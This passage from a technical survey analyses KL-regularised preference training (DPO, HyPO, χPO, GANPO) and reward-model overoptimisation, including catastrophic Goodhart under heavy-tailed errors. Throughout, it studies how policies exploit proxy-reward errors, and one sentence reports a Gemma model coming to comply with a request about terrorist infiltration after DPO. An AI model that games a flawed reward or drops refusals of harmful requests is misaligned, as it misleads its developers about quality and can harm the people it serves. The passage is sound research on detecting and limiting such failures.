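This coverage coefficient is one plus the *chi-squared divergence*, another standard measure of the distance between two distributions. To see this, expand the square in its definition:

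χ²(π‖π_ref) = Σ π_ref · (π/π_ref − 1)² = Σ π²/π_ref − 2 + 1 = C^π − 1.

The coefficient shows how far errors in the reward model can grow when the policy changes. Let e(y) be the error on response y. Reweighting the average and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π[|e|] = E_ref[ (π/π_ref) · |e| ] ≤ √( C^π · E_ref[e²] ).

The average error on the trained policy's responses is thus at most √C^π times the typical (root-mean-square) error on the reference policy's.

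Now take a response that the reference policy gives once in a million times, and raise it to 1%, leaving the relative probabilities of all the others unchanged. The divergence is

KL = 0.01 · ln(10,000) + 0.99 · ln(0.99) ≈ 0.082 nats,

but the coverage coefficient is 0.01 × 10,000 + 0.98 ≈ 101. The KL divergence counts the logarithm of the ratio, about 9.2, where the coefficient counts the ratio itself. If the reward model overrates this response by 5 and is right about everything else, its typical error is 0.005 on the reference policy's responses, and its average error is 0.05 on the trained policy's. That tenfold increase is almost exactly what the bound allows. A test on 10,000 reference responses would have a 1% chance of including the faulty one. With β = 0.5, overrating it by 5 is enough to make the optimal policy give it about 2% of the time.

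A low coverage coefficient guarantees a small divergence, since KL ≤ ln C^π, but the converse is false. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) state in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* that a KL constraint doesn't imply coverage, which remains a separate assumption. That assumption is demanding even for a small KL budget. If the reference policy gives some response probability e^(−100), a policy within 0.08 nats of the reference can multiply that probability by about e^93. A proof that relies on local coverage may therefore have a very large constant.

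### What the DPO loss leaves unmeasured

The reverse KL divergence is an average over the trained policy's responses, and DPO never samples any. Its loss contains the term β log(π/π_ref), which acts as an implicit reward, but only for responses in the dataset. Song and colleagues turn this into an argument with four steps:

1. With enough data, the best one can expect is an implicit reward that is accurate on average over the responses the reference policy gives.
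2. A response that the reference policy never gives contributes nothing to that average.
3. A policy can therefore give such a response often and still fit the data well.
4. The reverse KL divergence of that policy from the reference is infinite, so its penalised objective is minus infinity.

The proof uses three responses, A, B and C. Suppose the reference policy produces A and B half the time each and never produces C, and that raters like A and B equally. Let β = 0.1, and suppose DPO makes the implicit rewards of A and B each too low by 0.01. The probabilities of A and B are then 0.5 · e^(−0.1), or about 45% each, and the remaining 9.5% goes to C.

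Actual comparisons constrain the policy even less, because they show only differences in reward. If A and B fell to 5% each and C rose to 90%, the gap between the log ratios of A and B would still be zero, so the DPO loss would be the same as at the start.

The divergence in this example is infinite only because C has a reference probability of exactly zero, which a softmax never gives. If C instead starts at e^(−100), raising it to 9.5% produces a divergence of about 9 nats, and raising it to 90% produces about 90. Both are finite but still large enough to worry a developer. The loss permits such a policy, but the argument doesn't show that training will reach it, because Song and colleagues analyse what the data can determine and not which of the policies that fit the data gradient descent will produce.

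They also prove that global coverage would be enough to limit DPO's loss in the penalised objective to at most the order of C√ε, where ε is the average squared error of the implicit reward. With a C of 10⁴⁷⁰, this bound guarantees very little.

On-policy training measures the penalty on the responses the model now gives, so the measurement includes any response that has become common. If every score from the reward model lies between −R′ and R′, the optimal policy can gain at most 2R′ in reward over the reference policy. It must also do at least as well as the reference policy on the penalised objective, so its penalty can't exceed that gain, which gives KL ≤ 2R′/β. Song and colleagues conclude that local coverage at this divergence is sufficient.

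However, this limit on KL divergence is loose. It is 20 nats when scores lie between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1, and Pinsker's inequality allows any change in the response probabilities once the limit reaches 2 nats. The comparison also relies on bounded scores, because on-policy training would fail in the same example if the reward model gave C an infinite score. Song and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that developers routinely clip or normalise a reward model's output, whereas DPO's implicit reward has no natural bound.

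### Measuring the penalty on the model's own responses

Song and colleagues' remedy, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), keeps the DPO loss on the fixed comparisons and adds λ · KL(π‖π_ref), estimated from responses sampled from the current model. These responses need no labels or reward model. If the model gives a response more often than the reference policy does, the added term pushes that response's probability back down, whether or not the response appears in the dataset.

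HyPO had a higher win rate than DPO and stayed closer to the reference on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts and summaries, with GPT-4 as the judge. For the Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, the win rate was 46.4% with HyPO and 42.2% with DPO, and the divergence was 27 nats and 45 nats. For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rates were 50.5% and 44.4%, and the divergences were 49 and 69 nats. The summaries were at most 53 tokens long, so the larger DPO model had moved by an average of at least 1.3 nats per token. Ziegler and colleagues had aimed for 6 to 10 nats per response. DPO also drifted further from the reference than HyPO did over five passes through the same comparisons.

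HyPO's advantage over DPO was smaller on general chat. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated chat benchmark, from 26.0% to 28.4%, and HyPO raised it to 30.7%. On a second benchmark, MT-Bench, DPO lowered the score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. On the summaries, HyPO still did worse than published results for PPO. Measuring the penalty on the model's own responses therefore can't account for the whole advantage of on-policy training. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better than DPO's implicit one.

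### A penalty that grows with the possible error

Measuring the KL divergence correctly doesn't help with the rare response whose probability rose from one in a million to 1%, because that increase adds little to the divergence. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the penalty itself is too weak to guard against errors in the reward.

Let ε be the reward model's typical error on the reference policy's responses. By the coverage bound, it may overestimate a policy's average reward by up to ε√C^π. If the penalty is β · C^π, completing the square gives

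ε√C^π − β · C^π ≤ ε²/(4β).

The overestimate left after the chi-squared penalty therefore has a fixed limit, however far the policy moves. The KL penalty sets no such limit, because it can stay small while C^π grows. For the response raised to 1%, with ε = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the overestimate could be as large as 0.5. The KL penalty subtracts only 0.008, while a chi-squared penalty with the same coefficient subtracts 10.

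Huang and colleagues construct an example with four kinds of response and n comparisons. The version below uses n = 1,000 and β = 0.05. There is a 14% chance that neither of the rare responses appears in any comparison. The data then can't show which of the two is excellent, and the reward model may score the other one higher.

| Response | Reference policy | True reward | Learned reward | KL optimum | Chi-squared and KL optimum |
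|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common and decent | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 4% | 99% |
| Rare and excellent | 0.05% | 1 | 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Rare and bad | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 96% | 0.5% |
| Other bad responses | 49.9% | 0 | 0 | about 0 | 0.03% |

Both policies use the same faulty reward and the same β. The average true reward is 0.02 for the first and 0.50 for the second. A larger β would also protect the KL policy, but it would hold back justified changes. To avoid this failure, β has to stay above about 1/(2 ln n), where n is the number of comparisons. This threshold falls only from 0.072 to 0.036 as n grows from a thousand to a million.

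Chi-squared preference optimisation (χPO) changes one expression in the DPO loss. Writing z for π/π_ref, it replaces β log z with β(z + log z) for both responses and clips the difference between the two values. The z term comes from the chi-squared penalty, and the log z term comes from a KL penalty, which χPO keeps so that every probability stays above zero and the DPO derivation still works. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the new optimum can multiply a response's probability by at most 11, compared with 22,000 for the KL optimum.

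For any policy π* that one would like to match, χPO guarantees with high probability that

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ K · √( C^π* · log(|Π|/δ) / n ),

provided that β suits that policy. J is the average true reward, π̂ is the trained policy, |Π| is the number of candidate policies and δ is the permitted chance of failure. Only the coverage of π* matters, so the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy the data cover well, even if they cover others poorly. It doesn't promise to find excellent responses that the data lack. K grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and the proof assumes that the Bradley-Terry model is correct. Without that model, Huang and colleagues prove that no method can achieve a guarantee of this kind.

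In their experiment, they trained a Pythia model with a billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. The win rates against a baseline, as judged by GPT-4o, were:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

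The first row uses the usual settings, and there the difference between χPO and DPO is within the noise. χPO does much better when training is long or β is small, but the same β gives χPO a stronger penalty, and its policies stayed much closer to the reference. A comparison at equal divergence would show more clearly whether the shape of the penalty matters or only its strength. The experiment shows that χPO is far less sensitive to a poor choice of settings, but it doesn't show that χPO's best model is better than DPO's.

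### When the preferred response becomes less likely

DPO often lowers the probability of the responses that raters preferred. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses both start at 10%, and training moves them to 5% and 1%. The gap between their log ratios rises from zero to ln 5 ≈ 1.61, so the loss falls. The other 14 percentage points of probability have moved to other responses, and the loss doesn't depend on which ones.

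*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows both probabilities falling in a small Pythia model trained on HH-RLHF, even as the gap between them grows. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds the same fall on test data, so it isn't limited to the training pairs.

Part of this is arithmetic. Over responses sampled from the reference policy, the average change in log probability is

E_ref[ ln(π/π_ref) ] = −KL(π_ref‖π) ≤ 0,

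so the average must fall as soon as the policy changes at all. When the friendly Eiffel Tower answer rises from 25% to 50%, its log probability rises by 0.69 and the plain answer's falls by 0.41. Weighted by how often the reference policy gives each, the average change is −0.13.

*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes an argument, based on this formula, that DPO inevitably makes chosen responses less likely. Song and colleagues point out that this would require the chosen responses to have the same distribution as the reference policy's. If both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, only the average over the two has to fall, and the chosen response can still become more likely. Assuming the same distribution is more reasonable when developers have just fine-tuned the reference policy on the chosen responses, as they often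 do before DPO.

The effect is stronger when the chosen and rejected answers share most of their wording, because an update that makes one less likely tends to make the other less likely too. Another mechanism is the "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of a rejected response moves probability onto whatever was already most likely under the model.

Whether the fall is harmful depends on which responses gain probability. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls it benign if they are about as good as the chosen response, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example, if they mean the opposite. Chen and colleagues recount two of its findings. The first is that training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" can sharply raise the probability of "Yes". The second is that Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, at first refused to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate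 a government agency, but complied after DPO moved probability away from refusals.

Song and colleagues reply that the fall can be desirable. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 1, 5.5 and 10, the reference policy gives each a third of the time, and raters compare only the first two. If the reward is linear in the responses' features and the second response lies halfway between the others in feature space, we can infer from the comparisons that the third is best. (The paper prints the two reward weights in the opposite order, which would make the third response the worst.) With β = 3, the optimal policy gives the third response 79% of the time, and the second falls from 33% to 18%, although it was the better of the two that raters compared.

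They reproduced this in a simulation with 100 responses described by 16 features, where the comparisons covered only 50 of the responses. Both DPO and an on-policy method lowered the probability of the preferred responses and raised that of the best response, which was outside the data. When the responses shared no features, DPO still raised the average probability of those outside the data, but it had no information about their quality.

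The same fall in the probability of the chosen responses can therefore result from a correct extrapolation or a mistaken one, and the training comparisons don't show which. In Huang and colleagues' example, the probability of the decent answer fell from 50% to 4% because the reward model had wrongly given a bad answer the highest score, whereas χPO raised the decent answer's probability. The probability of the chosen responses is a poor measure of success by itself. Sampling responses from the trained model and judging their quality would be a more direct test.

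Developers have several ways to prevent the fall. *Unintentional Unalignment* recommends filtering out pairs whose two responses have very similar internal representations. Chen and colleagues object that such pairs may still contain useful information. Their method instead tests small random changes to the weights to find which ones make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, then combines the results into an update. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for alternatives to the KL divergence that stop both probabilities from falling towards zero.

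The simplest option is to add a supervised term that rewards imitating the chosen responses. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports little decline under a loss with such a term, but didn't test whether a decline would have occurred without it. But keeping chosen responses likely doesn't fully protect against reward errors. Huang and colleagues prove that DPO with a supervised term can still fail in a version of their example with rare responses, unless the set of possible policies has a mathematical property that language models lack.

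### How many comparisons the penalised objective needs

The penalty does reduce the number of comparisons needed for high accuracy. By the identity behind the reward tilt, a policy π falls short of the best possible penalised objective by exactly β · KL(π‖π*). If the reward model's errors e are small compared with β, the policy optimised against it falls short by about Var(e)/(2β). Halving the errors quarters this shortfall and typically takes four times as many comparisons. The number needed to come within ε of the optimum therefore grows as 1/ε, instead of the usual 1/ε² without a penalty.

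Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove this rate for small ε, along with a matching lower bound. They collect data in two stages, first from the reference policy and then from the policy fitted to that data. In terms of the penalty coefficient β (they use its inverse), the number of samples is of the order of

max( D²/β², 1/(βε) ),

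leaving out a factor for the complexity of the reward model. D measures how large an error on a single response can be, relative to the typical error on the reference policy's responses. In earlier analyses, poor coverage multiplied the whole requirement. Here it only sets a minimum, and beyond that the number needed for greater precision doesn't depend on coverage.

With fixed data, these results all depend on coverage. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) proves that single-policy coverage is necessary and sufficient for the faster rate. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) uses the same condition, which typically allows a much smaller constant than requiring coverage of every policy. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization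 under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) extends the result to the forward-KL penalty, where the usual proof fails because the curvature of the objective can depend on how small the reference probabilities are.

These results are consistent with Huang and colleagues' claim that KL is too weak. The 2025 method lowers its reward estimates where the data are sparse, which ordinary RLHF and DPO don't do. And the faster rate is for the penalised objective, so a policy can come very close to that objective's optimum when β is large and still be far from the best average reward.

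### Better coverage from on-policy data

Coverage can improve during training if the current model supplies the responses for new comparisons. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) analyses a version of DPO that repeatedly samples pairs from the current policy, has them labelled, and updates the policy, while keeping the original reference policy throughout. If the first batch is large enough, the update moves the policy closer to the optimum. The updated policy then produces the relevant responses more often, which makes the next batch more informative.

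They measure coverage by how much the features of sampled responses vary. If C is the worst coverage coefficient near the optimum, then learning the policy's weights to within ε from the original model's responses takes at least about C/ε² comparisons in the worst case. On-policy DPO needs a total of about

max( R²/ε², C · ln(R/ε) ),

where R limits the size of the weights. For C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, that is 100,000 comparisons for the offline method and about 4,000 for the on-policy one. The first batch must still contain about C comparisons, because it comes from the original model. The proof assumes a policy that is linear in fixed features and labels that follow the true reward.

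Kim and colleagues also describe how to work around poor initial coverage by drawing half of each batch from a fixed distribution chosen to vary every feature. In theory, two rounds are then enough. Computing that distribution requires knowing the features and solving a separate problem for each prompt, so the method would be hard to use with a real language model.

In the summarisation experiment, on-policy DPO kept improving for five rounds, while DPO trained for five passes on the first round's data levelled off early and then got worse. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-adjusted win rate of a Llama-3-8B model rose from 32.0% to 41.3% after three offline passes and to 45.4% after three on-policy rounds. The on-policy runs also received new labels in every round, so these experiments don't separate the effect of better coverage from the effect of more comparisons.

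Reward models, not people, supplied the labels. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, the offline model scored 57.2% and the on-policy model 55.5%, both above the original model's 52.5%. Better coverage doesn't guarantee that the two responses in a pair differ in accuracy.

### Penalising changes in internal representations

All the penalties so far depend on the probabilities of responses, not on their meaning. *Latent Adversarial Regularization for Offline Preference Optimization* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes penalising changes in a model's internal representations instead.

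GANPO runs the current model and the reference model on the same chosen and rejected responses and records their last-layer activations. Two discriminator networks, one for chosen responses and one for rejected ones, learn to tell the two models' activations apart. The language model then trains on the usual DPO loss plus a term that rewards it for making its activations hard to distinguish from the reference model's. With ideal discriminators, optimising this term amounts to minimising a divergence between the two distributions of activations, even though that divergence cannot be calculated directly.

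Adding this term to DPO raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 27.8% to 29.7% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and from 32.3% to 33.9% for Llama-3-8B, without making responses longer. The advantage over DPO grew when Jiang and colleagues raised the sampling temperature. In a test at very high temperatures, the discriminator's scores also correlated better with those of a strong outside reward model than a small reward model's scores did, though both were trained on the same data. At a temperature of 1.5, the correlation was 0.59 for the discriminator and 0.14 for the small reward model. At 2.0, the correlations were 0.52 and −0.50.

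GANPO still takes its activations from responses in the dataset, so like DPO it doesn't measure how the model behaves on responses it generates itself. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it may also inherit flaws in the reference model's representations. It is also unlikely to protect facts in particular. On TruthfulQA, the Gemma model scored 55.7% with GANPO and 55.3% with DPO alone. Changing "1889" to "1887" may barely alter these representations, as with the text embeddings Movva and colleagues used, so the penalty might do little to prevent such a change.

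## How reward errors grow within a budget

A reward model can be accurate on nearly everything the reference policy writes and still mislead a policy trained to score highly on it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this effect in detail, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge responses at every stage of training would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of human judges.

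### Gold and proxy reward models

The stand-in, the *gold* reward model, had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained *proxy* reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels, and optimised a language model against a proxy with either best-of-N or PPO. Because they treated the gold score as true quality, they could track the proxy's errors throughout optimisation.

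As the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for √KL, they found that the change in the gold score followed

best-of-N: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·ln d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each proxy. The best-of-N curve is back at zero when the divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly and takes about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000.

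Larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

The experiment leaves out one source of error. Real raters sometimes choose a response that only appears to be what they want, but the gold model's choices can't be wrong in this way because the gold model defines quality. Gao and colleagues call this omission the main limitation of their work.

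### How an accurate reward model misleads

A small example produces the same kind of curve. Suppose response length L, measured in standard deviations from the average, is normally distributed under the reference policy. True quality is L − 0.2L², which rises with length until L = 2.5 and then falls. Fewer than 1% of reference responses are longer than that. The best linear fit to quality on the reference policy's responses is a reward of L plus a constant, which accounts for 93% of the variation in quality.

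The reward tilt moves the average of L from 0 to m = 1/β without changing its spread. The divergence is then m²/2, the reward rises by m, and true quality changes by m − 0.2m².

| Shift in average length (m) | Divergence in nats | Gain in reward | Change in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.8 |
| 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.5 | +1.25 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 18 | 6 | −1.2 |

The change in quality is d · (1.41 − 0.4d), the form that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-N. The covariance between quality and reward under the current policy falls to zero at the peak and is negative beyond it. The example doesn't prove that their proxies failed in this way, but their explanation is similar. They attribute most of the decline to responses unlike the proxy's training data, and give length as an illustration.

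Random noise in the reward wouldn't be enough to make the gold score decline. If the proxy score is true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with the same variance, half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in true quality, however hard one optimises. Because the gold score did fall, Gao and colleagues conclude that either the errors had some other distribution or something besides noise contributed.

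### The divergence of best-of-N

Researchers usually calculate the divergence of best-of-N with a formula. Rank the reference policy's responses by reward on a scale from 0 to 1, so that the rank u of a random response is uniform. The highest of N independent ranks has density N·u^(N−1), which gives

KL = ∫ N·u^(N−1) · ln( N·u^(N−1) ) du = ln N − (N−1)/N.

For N = 64 this is 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats. Because of the logarithm, even N = 60,000 gives only 10 nats.

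Mroueh (2024) shows in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that the formula is exact if the reward varies continuously, every response has its own score, and no single response has a positive probability. Text doesn't quite meet these conditions. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that for a language model the formula is an upper bound, and that it can be far too high. If a model has two equally likely answers and one scores higher, best-of-N can at most make that answer certain, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. At N = 64, the formula gives more than four times that value.

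The formula is nearly exact for long responses. Its error is at most 2N(N−1) times the probability of the most likely response. If no response has a probability above one in a million, the formula is off by less than 0.01 nats at N = 64. It can be less accurate for a question such as when the Eiffel Tower opened, because many of the 64 samples may be the same short answer.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise the proxy. They therefore advise against using KL to compare how much different methods optimise. Training can change a policy in ways that increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score.

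### The penalty and early stopping

The reinforcement learning runs described so far had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, making it stronger caused the gold score to level off earlier but didn't change the score at any given divergence. They compare the penalty's effect to early stopping, which means ending an unpenalised run before the gold score falls. They also warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings of the training run.

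The result makes sense if unpenalised training passes through the tilted policies in order, from the weakest tilt to the strongest. Stopping at 3 nats would then give the same policy as using a penalty that holds training at 3 nats. In the length example, β only determines where on the curve the policy ends up.

The one difference was that, at the same divergence, penalised runs had higher proxy scores than unpenalised ones, with no measurable gain in the gold score. PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy from its recent version. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty, though Gao and colleagues could not say why.

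Later experiments suggest that the path of training also matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares periodically resetting the reference policy with lowering β on a schedule, two methods that should reach the same optimum if every stage converges. Lowering β gave a better gold score than keeping it fixed, and resetting the reference gave a better score still. The paper attributes this to resets keeping the policy near a region where the reward model has already proved accurate, whereas lowering β only weakens the penalty for moving away from the original model.

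Whether a KL penalty helps also depends on the reward model. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a policy trained on an ordinary proxy did much better with the penalty, but one trained on a reward model fine-tuned to score unfamiliar responses cautiously did better without it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a policy with a smaller KL budget still maximises the wrong objective, and recommends correcting the reward.

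### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but its results follow a similar curve. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones.

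For all three methods, the win rate first rose and then fell as the divergence grew. Runs with a small β often did best after a quarter of the first pass through the data and got worse as they moved further from the reference. The smallest model's win rate began to fall almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, although a quadratic in √KL fitted about equally well.

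Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and divergence but did not remove the decline. A bigger problem for developers is that the usual training statistics did not reveal the decline. For DPO and SLiC, both the loss and the implicit reward's accuracy in predicting preferences had little relation to the win rate.

In *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025), such methods likewise peaked after 30 to 40% of the data. The paper reweights the training examples to account for the difference between the fixed data and the current policy. With this change, performance kept improving or stayed level later in training, at a much lower divergence. This fits the earlier account of DPO, in which the loss constrains the policy only on responses in the dataset.

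### Unlimited reward at almost no divergence

In the length example, the policy had to move a long way before quality fell below its starting level. But *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the reward model's errors are extreme enough, a policy can collect a huge false reward while hardly moving. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

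The proxy reward equals true quality V plus an error X. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−ct), and *light-tailed* otherwise. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, then for any target M and any ε > 0 there is a policy with an average proxy reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε. If true quality is light-tailed, its average can hardly change when ε is small, so nearly all the extra reward is error.

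Suppose that P(X > t) = t^(−2) for t above 1. An error above one million then has a probability of 10^(−12). Raise this to 0.001 and scale down everything else in proportion:

KL = 0.001 · ln(10⁹) + 0.999 · ln(0.999) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats.

Each favoured response has an error of more than a million, so the average reward rises by at least about 1,000. With this tail, errors above a million average two million, so the gain is nearer 2,000. If true quality lies between 0 and 1, its average changes by at most 0.001.

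Larger, rarer errors can add as much reward with even less KL divergence. Giving a probability of one in a million to errors above a billion also adds at least 1,000 to the expected reward, for about 0.00003 nats. With a penalty coefficient β just above 100,000, the penalty would exceed the gain from the first change but not the second. Whatever β a developer chooses, some still rarer error adds more reward than the penalty subtracts.

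The tail of the error distribution matters because the KL divergence from favouring a rare response grows with the logarithm of its improbability, while the benefit grows with the size of the error. For an exponential tail, that logarithm is proportional to the error, so the divergence grows in proportion to the benefit. The table compares three kinds of error.

| Distribution of the error | Largest gain for 0.02 nats | Divergence needed to gain 1,000 |
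|---|---|---|
| Normal, with standard deviation 1 | 0.2 | 500,000 nats |
| Exponential, P(X > t) = e^(−t) | 0.21 | 993 nats |
| P(X > t) = t^(−2) | no limit | as little as one likes |

The first row uses the earlier small-step formula, σ√(2·KL). Mroueh proves that no algorithm can exceed this value at any distance if the reward's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution.

The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them, and on-policy training is very unlikely to sample a response with a probability of 10^(−12). Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on training dynamics and reward and divergence may well both grow instead. But they expect a fixed KL budget to be dangerous too, because once a policy earns a large reward from rare errors, it can gain more by making those errors more extreme than by improving ordinary answers.

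### Best-of-N and other penalties under heavy tails

Best-of-N can't raise the probability of any response by more than a factor of N. With N = 64, the probability of an error above a million therefore stays below 64 in 10^12, and the average error rises only from 2 to about 14. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that for a family of heavy tails somewhat lighter than t^(−2), the reward under best-of-N grows only as a power of ln N, and they conclude that best-of-N avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart.

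That conclusion concerns the proxy reward, and the chosen responses may still be no better than average. Kwa and colleagues also analyse a policy that accepts only responses scoring above a threshold. If the errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average quality of the accepted responses returns to its original level as the threshold rises, because almost every very high score comes from a large error. The same should happen with best-of-N when N is large.

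Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes a version of the chi-squared divergence and gives more weight to large probability ratios. To test it, they made a proxy's scores heavy-tailed by raising their absolute values to a power of up to 10 and keeping their signs. Under the KL penalty, training became unstable and a higher proxy score no longer reliably meant a higher score from a stronger reward model. The Rényi penalty gave smoother results.

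This transformation doesn't change the ranking of responses, so best-of-N would choose the same ones. Training with a KL penalty, however, depends on the scores themselves, so one reward model may be much more dangerous to train against than another that ranks responses equally well.

### Whether real reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses written by Llama 2 7B-chat were roughly normal, as were the Pythia model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens. The evidence was ambiguous for Starling's scores on random tokens.

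They also searched automatically for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one scored only about two points above the average, and its probability under Llama was around e^(−1340). A policy that produced it 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of divergence and less than 0.03 to the average reward. The sequence is extremely improbable and its reward is modest, which is the opposite of what the theorem requires.

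These two models seem safe from the extreme case, but a sample of 16,000 responses can't show what happens once in a million, and the search covered a minute part of the possible sequences. The researchers also measured the tail of the reward rather than the tail of the error, and a light-tailed reward suggests but doesn't prove that the error is light-tailed. Zhang and colleagues agree that open reward models usually look light-tailed on familiar prompts, but they found heavy-tailed scores when they attacked reward models with token sequences chosen to exploit their weaknesses. Optimisation against a reward model is also a search for such weaknesses, so results on familiar prompts may be a poor guide to a long training run.

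### Whether bounded scores solve the problem

A developer can rule out unlimited reward by clipping the scores, since Pinsker's inequality then limits how far the average score can rise. Even without clipping, every reward model has a highest score, because only finitely many texts fit in its limited context. Kwa and colleagues note this and treat a distribution as heavy-tailed if it behaves like a heavy-tailed distribution over the range that matters.

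Bounded rewards don't prevent ordinary overoptimisation. In the accuracy-and-polish example, every reward was 0 or 1, and accuracy still fell from 60% to 45%. In Huang and colleagues' example, rewards were between 0 and 1, and the KL-penalised policy gave a bad response 96% of the time.

A limit on how wrong any score can be would help. If every response's proxy score is within ε of its true quality, Mroueh's analysis implies that the true improvement from best-of-64 is at most 1.84ε less than the apparent improvement, and this shortfall cannot exceed 2ε for any N. A reward model that is accurate on average has no such guarantee, because its largest errors may be on rare responses.

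Clipping can also introduce its own error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading system. Financial returns really are heavy-tailed, so one trained with clipped rewards would have no reason to avoid enormous losses.

### Whether the errors are independent of quality

The outcome is much better when the errors have light tails and are independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty then raises true quality without limit, provided quality has no upper limit. The normally distributed noise considered earlier is an example, and there half of each gain in proxy reward is real.

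Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. If reward models had light-tailed, independent errors, Gao and colleagues should not have seen the gold score fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that large errors go together with low quality, though they can't rule out that the proxies in Gao and colleagues' study had heavy tails. The length example shows that this dependence is enough to make quality fall. Its error, 0.2L², is light-tailed, but the longest responses have both the largest errors and the lowest quality.

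It isn't even enough for the errors to average zero at every level of quality. In a counterexample from the same paper, quality has a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Responses within one standard deviation of the average get a random error with standard deviation 2, and the others get none. A score above 6 is then about a million times as likely to come from a middling response as from an excellent one. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the accepted responses levels off instead of growing. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It should be 1, because the better of the middling responses pass a high threshold more often.)

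A developer who wants to know whether a reward model will stay reliable under more optimisation therefore needs to check the quality of the responses it scores highest. The model's average accuracy and the shape of its score distribution are not enough to determine this.

### How the useful budget grows with data

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of comparison data affects overoptimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true rewards of different responses are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and prove that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the gain in true reward is at most

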